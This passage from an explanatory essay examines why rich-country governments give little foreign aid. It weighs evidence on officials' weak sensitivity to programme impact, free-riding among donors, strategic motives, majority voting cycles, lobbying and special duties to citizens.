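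The elasticity of officials' valuations with respect to impact was 0.33, so they valued a programme with a thousand times the impact only about ten times as much. An elasticity of 1 would have meant that they valued programmes in proportion to impact. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey, gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45. Even at the top of that range, officials would value the stronger programme only 22 times as much. In a similar survey of 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, though the difference from the officials could be due to chance.

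Toma and Bell tested whether officials don't care much about impact, perhaps because they get the same credit for launching a programme whether it helps a thousand people or a million. They gave officials two decision aids that added no new facts. One showed a strong and a weaker version of the same programme side by side, and raised the elasticity by 0.26. The other calculated the yearly cost per person helped, and raised it by 0.20. If the original answers had reflected what officials wanted, presenting the same facts more clearly should have made no difference. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* also reports that when Toma and Bell asked the public how much people's valuations change if impact rises tenfold, the median answer was ten. People seem to expect valuations to follow impact much more closely than their own do.

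To explain the weak response, Toma and Bell suggest that officials start from a rough prior idea of what a programme achieves and adjust it too little. If the real impact is m and the prior idea is p, the official perceives

λm + (1 − λ)p

where λ is between 0 and 1. Consider again the ministry that was equally likely to choose a home programme producing 10 units of welfare and one abroad producing 60, which implied a welfare weight of 0.167. Suppose λ is 1/3 and officials expect any programme to produce about 10 units. They still see the home programme as worth 10, but they see the one abroad as worth 26.7. Their indifference now implies a weight of 10 / 26.7, or 0.375.

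The effect on weights inferred from whole aid budgets could be larger. Suppose a dollar does M times as much good abroad as at home, after allowing for waste, but officials respond to this with an elasticity of e, so they treat the dollar as though it did Mᵉ times as much good. They are then content with the budget when the weight w equals 1/Mᵉ.

| Elasticity e | Weight if aid does 10 times as much good | Weight if aid does 50 times as much good |
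|---|---|---|
| 1 (in proportion to impact) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.59 (officials, side by side) | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 (officials, one programme at a time) | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 0.21 (public) | 0.62 | 0.44 |

An official who seems to give a foreigner a fiftieth of the weight they give a citizen might therefore actually give them more than a quarter. But this assumes that officials respond as weakly to the difference between helping at home and abroad as they did to differences between versions of one programme. Officials in the experiment were never asked to compare citizens with foreigners.

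The experiment is also a limited guide to real budgets. The programmes were hypothetical, only 13% of the officials invited took part, and real funding decisions can take months. But many participants knew that the researchers had chosen them for their work with evidence, so they should have been more responsive than most. More seriously, both aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials placed on weak programmes, and hardly changed the value they placed on the strongest. Clearer information might therefore lead a government to cut weak programmes at home without sending the savings abroad.

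A direct test would be to show budget officials what the same money would achieve at home and abroad. Officials who had underestimated how much more it achieves abroad would probably want to move money there, while those with little concern for foreigners would probably leave the budget as it is.

### Waiting for other donors to pay

Residents of the town with the dirty river gave nothing to the collection but would have voted for a tax. People who care about the poor can behave the same way. Economists call something a public good if one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. A world with less hunger has both properties for anyone who cares about hunger. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls such things moral public goods, and *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, traces the idea back to the economist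 Milton Friedman.

Suppose a country has 10 million taxpayers, each of whom values a dollar reaching a poor person abroad as much as a millionth of a dollar of their own. None of them will donate, because a donated dollar is worth only a ten-thousandth of a cent to the donor. But a tax of $1 each would send $10 million abroad, which is worth $10 to each taxpayer, so they would all gain from the tax even though they care very little about people abroad.

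Citizens may give little because each waits for others to give. Governments can overcome this by taxing everyone, yet they still give little. Waiting can explain low aid budgets only if governments also wait for other governments to give.

Suppose there are ten equally large donor countries. A dollar does 50 times as much good abroad as at home, all of it arrives, and each government values foreigners' welfare at 1/100 of its own citizens'. A government that gives a dollar alone loses 1 unit of welfare at home for a gain abroad that it values at 50/100, or 0.5, so it gives nothing. If all ten agree to give a dollar each, each government loses 1 unit at home, values the loss to the other nine countries' taxpayers at 0.09, and values the total gain abroad at 5. All ten should want the agreement, though each would do even better if the others gave and it didn't.

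An observer who sees these governments give nothing can infer that w is at most 1/50, but not that they would also refuse to give together. Governments with a weight of 1/1,000 would refuse, because ten dollars of aid would be worth only 0.5 to each of them. One could distinguish the two cases by offering a binding agreement under which each donor's contribution depends on the others'.

Critics of Christiano's account point out that governments have negotiated treaties on pollution and arms control, but nothing comparable on aid. The 0.7% target could have become such an agreement, but donors face no penalty for missing it. Donors negotiate what each will pay into the World Bank, though this covers only a small part of aid. Defenders can reply that states often break their promises on climate change too, so the lack of a binding treaty on aid shows how hard it is to make governments cooperate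 and is only weak evidence that they don't care about people abroad.

The theory has more trouble explaining how aid varies with a country's size. If each citizen of a rich country values poverty relief equally, the American government should get far more benefit from a dollar of aid than Luxembourg's, because it has hundreds of times as many citizens to enjoy the result. It should therefore give a larger share of national income, but in 2025 its share was about a tenth of Luxembourg's. Chance might put a few small countries at the top of the ranking, since there are many of them, but it wouldn't explain why the largest economy is so far down.

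Evidence on private donations is also mixed. Kaufmann, McGuirk and Vicente's *Foreign Aid Preferences and Perceptions in Donor Countries* used surveys of almost 90,000 people in 24 countries between 2005 and 2008. People who treat aid as a public good should donate less if they think their government already gives a lot. But respondents who believed government aid was higher by 1 percentage point of national income said they gave 0.09 points more of their household income, though some may just have picked high numbers for every question. Where actual government aid was 1 point higher, people donated 0.64 points less, but most had little idea how much their government gave. Kaufmann and colleagues think donations were lower because charities with government funding put less effort into raising money from the public.

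Even an agreement that everyone kept might not increase giving. Forethought notes that people today behave roughly as though they set aside a fixed share of their resources for each purpose, however much that purpose costs. The logarithmic model of gifts has this property: a giver who learns that nine others will match each dollar gives the same amount as before, because matching multiplies the benefit of small and large gifts alike. If governments behave this way, pooling their aid would make each donor's dollar achieve more by that donor's standards but would leave budgets unchanged.

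### Aid that buys influence

Aid can also serve a donor's trade and diplomacy. Alesina and Dollar (2000), in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, found that politics and strategy shaped the direction of aid as much as the recipients' poverty and policies did. In the abstract of their earlier working paper, they had claimed that politics and strategy mattered much more. Former colonies and political allies received more aid, although countries that became democratic also gained some.

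Hoeffler and Outram (2008), in *Need, Merit or Self-Interest*, reached a more favourable conclusion about donors. They studied aid from 22 donors to 186 recipients between 1980 and 2004. They measured need by income per person and aid from other donors, and self-interest by trade and how often a recipient voted with the donor at the United Nations. Differences between donors that were unrelated to the recipient accounted for about half of the aid their model predicted. Of the remaining variation, need accounted for 36% and self-interest for about 16%. A recipient's merit, measured by economic growth, democracy and human rights, accounted for only 2% of predicted aid.

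Hoeffler and Outram conclude that earlier research had exaggerated self-interest. But their measures of self-interest don't include colonial ties, so the 16% figure may be too low. Averages also hide large exceptions, such as Egypt and Israel, which together received more than 40% of American bilateral aid. In 1980 they ranked 98th and 23rd out of 208 countries by income per person. United Nations votes are also hard to interpret, since a country may vote with a donor because of the aid or because the two already agree.

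Isopi and Mavrotas (2006) analysed 20 donors separately in *Aid Allocation and Aid Effectiveness* and found that most had both selfish and altruistic motives, in very different proportions. They also cite research showing that Nordic countries, unlike the average donor, did not give more to their political allies.

Strategic motives don't make low budgets any easier to reconcile with high concern. If a government gets something in return for its aid, it must care less about the recipients than the budget suggests. Suppose a dollar spent at home is worth 1 to the government, and a dollar of aid brings diplomatic or commercial benefits worth g. The budget is then right by the government's standards when

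w × s × R^ε + g = 1

where s is again the share that arrives and R^ε is how much more a dollar is worth to the recipients. If a fifth arrives and a dollar is worth 50 times as much abroad, w is 0.1 when g is zero but only 0.05 when g is 0.5.

But strategy can also hide concern. Suppose a development minister knows that the foreign ministry will send any extra aid to a middle-income ally, where a dollar is worth only 10 times as much as at home. A minister who cares nothing for the alliance could then oppose a larger budget with any w up to 0.5. An observer who assumed that the money would go to the poorest countries would conclude that w was at most 0.1.

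An observer can separate strategic aid from aid based on need by looking at times when a country becomes more useful to donors without becoming poorer. Kaufmann and colleagues cite one such test, which linked a temporary seat on the UN Security Council to more World Bank projects. A government that gave only out of concern would have no reason to give a country more because it had gained a seat.

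Most of this research is about how donors divide their aid, not how much they give. In *Determinants of Donor Generosity*, Fuchs, Dreher and Nunnenkamp (2014) studied the size of 22 donors' aid budgets from 1976 to 2011. The factors that mattered included terrorist incidents, Russian military capacity and imports from developing countries, which all fit the view that donors give for strategic reasons. But they also included the donor's income, whether it had set up an independent aid agency, and inertia, so a budget may partly reflect habit.

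### When a parliament has no ranking

All the formulas so far treat a government as if it had one set of values, but groups of people set budgets. Suppose three legislators have to decide what to do with a billion dollars.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Foreign aid | Hospitals | Tax cut |
| Omar | Hospitals | Tax cut | Foreign aid |
| Ruth | Tax cut | Foreign aid | Hospitals |

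Lena and Ruth vote for aid over hospitals, Lena and Omar vote for hospitals over a tax cut, and Omar and Ruth vote for a tax cut over aid. Each legislator has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a circle, so no utility function can represent them.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't help. An observer who fits the noisily rational model to these three votes will find them most probable if all three options have the same value. They will conclude that the parliament doesn't mind what happens to the money and votes at random, although all three legislators have firm views and would vote the same way every time.

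The order of the votes determines what the parliament does with the money. If it first chooses between aid and hospitals, aid wins but then loses to the tax cut. If it first chooses between hospitals and the tax cut, hospitals win but then lose to aid. If it first chooses between the tax cut and aid, the tax cut wins but then loses to hospitals. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore produce any of the three results, and an observer who saw only the final budget would infer a different set of values in each case, even though the same three people voted.

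Cycles like this can't occur if voters disagree only about an amount, and each likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the legislators want to give 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of national income, 0.3% beats any other proposal, because two of the three will always oppose moving away from it. The parliament then behaves like one consistent person. Kaufmann and colleagues use a model of this kind, in which voters decide separately on the tax rate and on subsidies at home. Cycles become possible when voters decide on several uses of the money at once, as in a real budget.

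Even with single-peaked preferences, the weight inferred from the budget is only the median legislator's. If the legislator who wants 1% came to want 5%, the parliament would still give 0.3%. A budget can therefore be low even when almost half of those who vote on it care intensely about people abroad.

If a voting cycle is keeping aid low, aid should win against some alternatives and lose to others, and the outcome should depend on the order of the votes. If most legislators instead have little concern for foreigners, aid should lose to both hospitals and tax cuts, whatever the order.

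### Do voters and lobbies set the budget?

Ministers who want to stay in office have to consider what voters think. *Voters Get What They Want (When They Pay Attention)* (Heinrich, Kobayashi and Long, 2018) examines when they do so in decisions about aid to governments that abuse human rights. Some earlier researchers treated the donor state as a single actor that weighs human rights against strategic benefits. Others assumed that citizens care only about morality and push a reluctant government to act on it.

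Heinrich and colleagues suggest that citizens make the strategic trade-off themselves. In a 2015 experiment, Americans were less willing to cut off aid to a repressive government if the relationship benefited the United States. Actual American aid followed the same pattern for countries that were often in the news, but less closely for countries that got little coverage, presumably because officials didn't expect voters to notice.

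This makes it harder to attribute strategic aid to cynical ministers, since voters may want the benefits too. It also means an observer could infer different values from the same government depending on which recipients were in the news. But wars and disasters attract journalists and also change how much aid a country needs and how useful it is as an ally, so the events themselves could explain part of the difference.

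On the overall amount of aid, Kaufmann and colleagues found an enormous apparent gap between voters and governments. People wanted to give 3.14% of national income on average, while their governments gave 0.37%. But people thought that their governments were already giving 2.65%, so most of the gap comes from misinformation. Kaufmann and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the aid that people want by the ratio of actual to perceived aid. Applied to these averages, the adjustment gives

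3.14 × 0.37 / 2.65 = 0.44

On this measure, people wanted to give 0.44% of national income, only slightly more than the 0.37% governments were giving. The adjustment assumes that people care about the change from the current level rather than the level itself. Someone who sincerely believes a rich country should give 3% would object to the adjustment.

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that lobbying helps explain why governments give less aid than voters want. In their model, richer people prefer less aid because they pay more of the tax that funds it, and politicians listen to them more where money can buy influence. To measure this influence, they used a survey in which business executives rated how common bribes, illegal donations and political favours were in their country. When lobbying was higher by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries, aid was lower by about 0.37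 percentage points of national income, which is as large as the average aid budget. The median voter's preferences also predicted aid, but mainly in the more democratic countries.

The result is only a correlation across two dozen countries. The donors with the least lobbying include Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which are unusual in many ways that the researchers' controls may not capture. The proposed mechanism also looks too weak to produce such a large effect. The richest fifth of people wanted only about 0.13 percentage points less aid than the poorest two fifths, while the average person wanted more than 3%. A more likely explanation, which Kaufmann and colleagues also mention, might be that lobbies win money for their own causes and leave less for everything else. Some lobbies increase aid, such as the American farmers and shipping companies that profit from food aid.

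If lobbying keeps aid down, aid should rise after a country limits political donations, even if the same ministers remain in office. The limits should make no difference if aid is low because ministers have little concern for foreigners.

### Putting citizens first

A father who pays for his daughter's dental care could have used the money to feed a stranger's child for months. He may still think that the two children matter equally, but that looking after his daughter is his responsibility. A government could take the same view of its citizens, who pay its taxes, obey its laws and have nobody else to run their hospitals.

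This view leads to the same budgets as low concern. Suppose one official gives foreigners a weight of 1/10. Another gives them a weight of 1 but believes that duty requires putting citizens first unless foreigners would gain more than ten times as much. The two will always divide money between citizens and foreigners in the same way, so we can't tell them apart from those choices. An estimate of w from a budget therefore measures, at best, how much foreigners count in spending decisions, which may differ from how much the official thinks they matter.

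Other kinds of decision can distinguish the two officials. Suppose both advise a private foundation that has no duty to any country. The second should recommend spending the money wherever it does the most good, while the first should still favour fellow citizens unless foreigners would gain ten times as much.

Or suppose that storing a factory's toxic waste safely would reduce citizens' welfare by 1 unit, while dumping it in a neighbouring country would reduce welfare there by 2 units. The first official counts the neighbours' loss as 0.2 and dumps the waste. The second is likely to store it, because a special duty to help your own people doesn't usually include permission to harm others. The test works best when the people at risk can't retaliate, since fear of retaliation might lead the first official to store the waste too.

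Special duties to citizens explain low spending on some kinds of aid better than on others. They easily explain why a government builds roads at home and not abroad. But most people who believe in special duties also accept a duty to save strangers' lives when the sacrifice is very small, and filling the gap in the World Food Programme's funding would take only a tiny share of donors' income. Promises also create duties, and a government that pledged 0.7% knew at the time that it had citizens to look after, so that duty alone can't explain why it gives half as much.

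### Several explanations at once

Most of these explanations can be true of the same budget, and some of them partly offset each other. Suppose again that a dollar is worth 50 times as much abroad and that a fifth of it arrives, so that aid does 10 times as much good as spending at home. Taken at face value, the budget implies that officials give foreigners a weight of 0.10. If officials respond to impact with an elasticity of 0.33, the implied weight rises to 0.47. If diplomatic benefits also make up a quarter of what the last dollar of aid is worth to the government, it falls to 0.35. Officials may
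 give foreigners that weight in the budget out of duty to their citizens, while believing that everyone matters equally.

Strategic motives and the influence of voters are also compatible, since the voters Heinrich and colleagues studied wanted strategic benefits themselves. Free-riding and a weak response to impact are harder to reconcile. A government that holds back because other donors will pay must be considering what those donors' money achieves, yet the officials in Toma and Bell's experiment took little notice of impact even when it was listed in front of them. But both could occur at different levels of government, if finance ministers bargain shrewdly over each country's share while programme staff barely distinguish a good clinic from an excellent one.

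Each of these explanations is compatible with low concern. Officials who underestimate the benefits of aid may also care little about the people who would receive it, and a government that free-rides on other donors might refuse a binding agreement if offered one. Evidence for another explanation therefore widens the range of welfare weights that fit a budget, but doesn't show that the true weight is high. Majority cycles are different because, if the order of the votes decided the budget, the parliament as a whole has no welfare weight to estimate, even though each legislator still has one.
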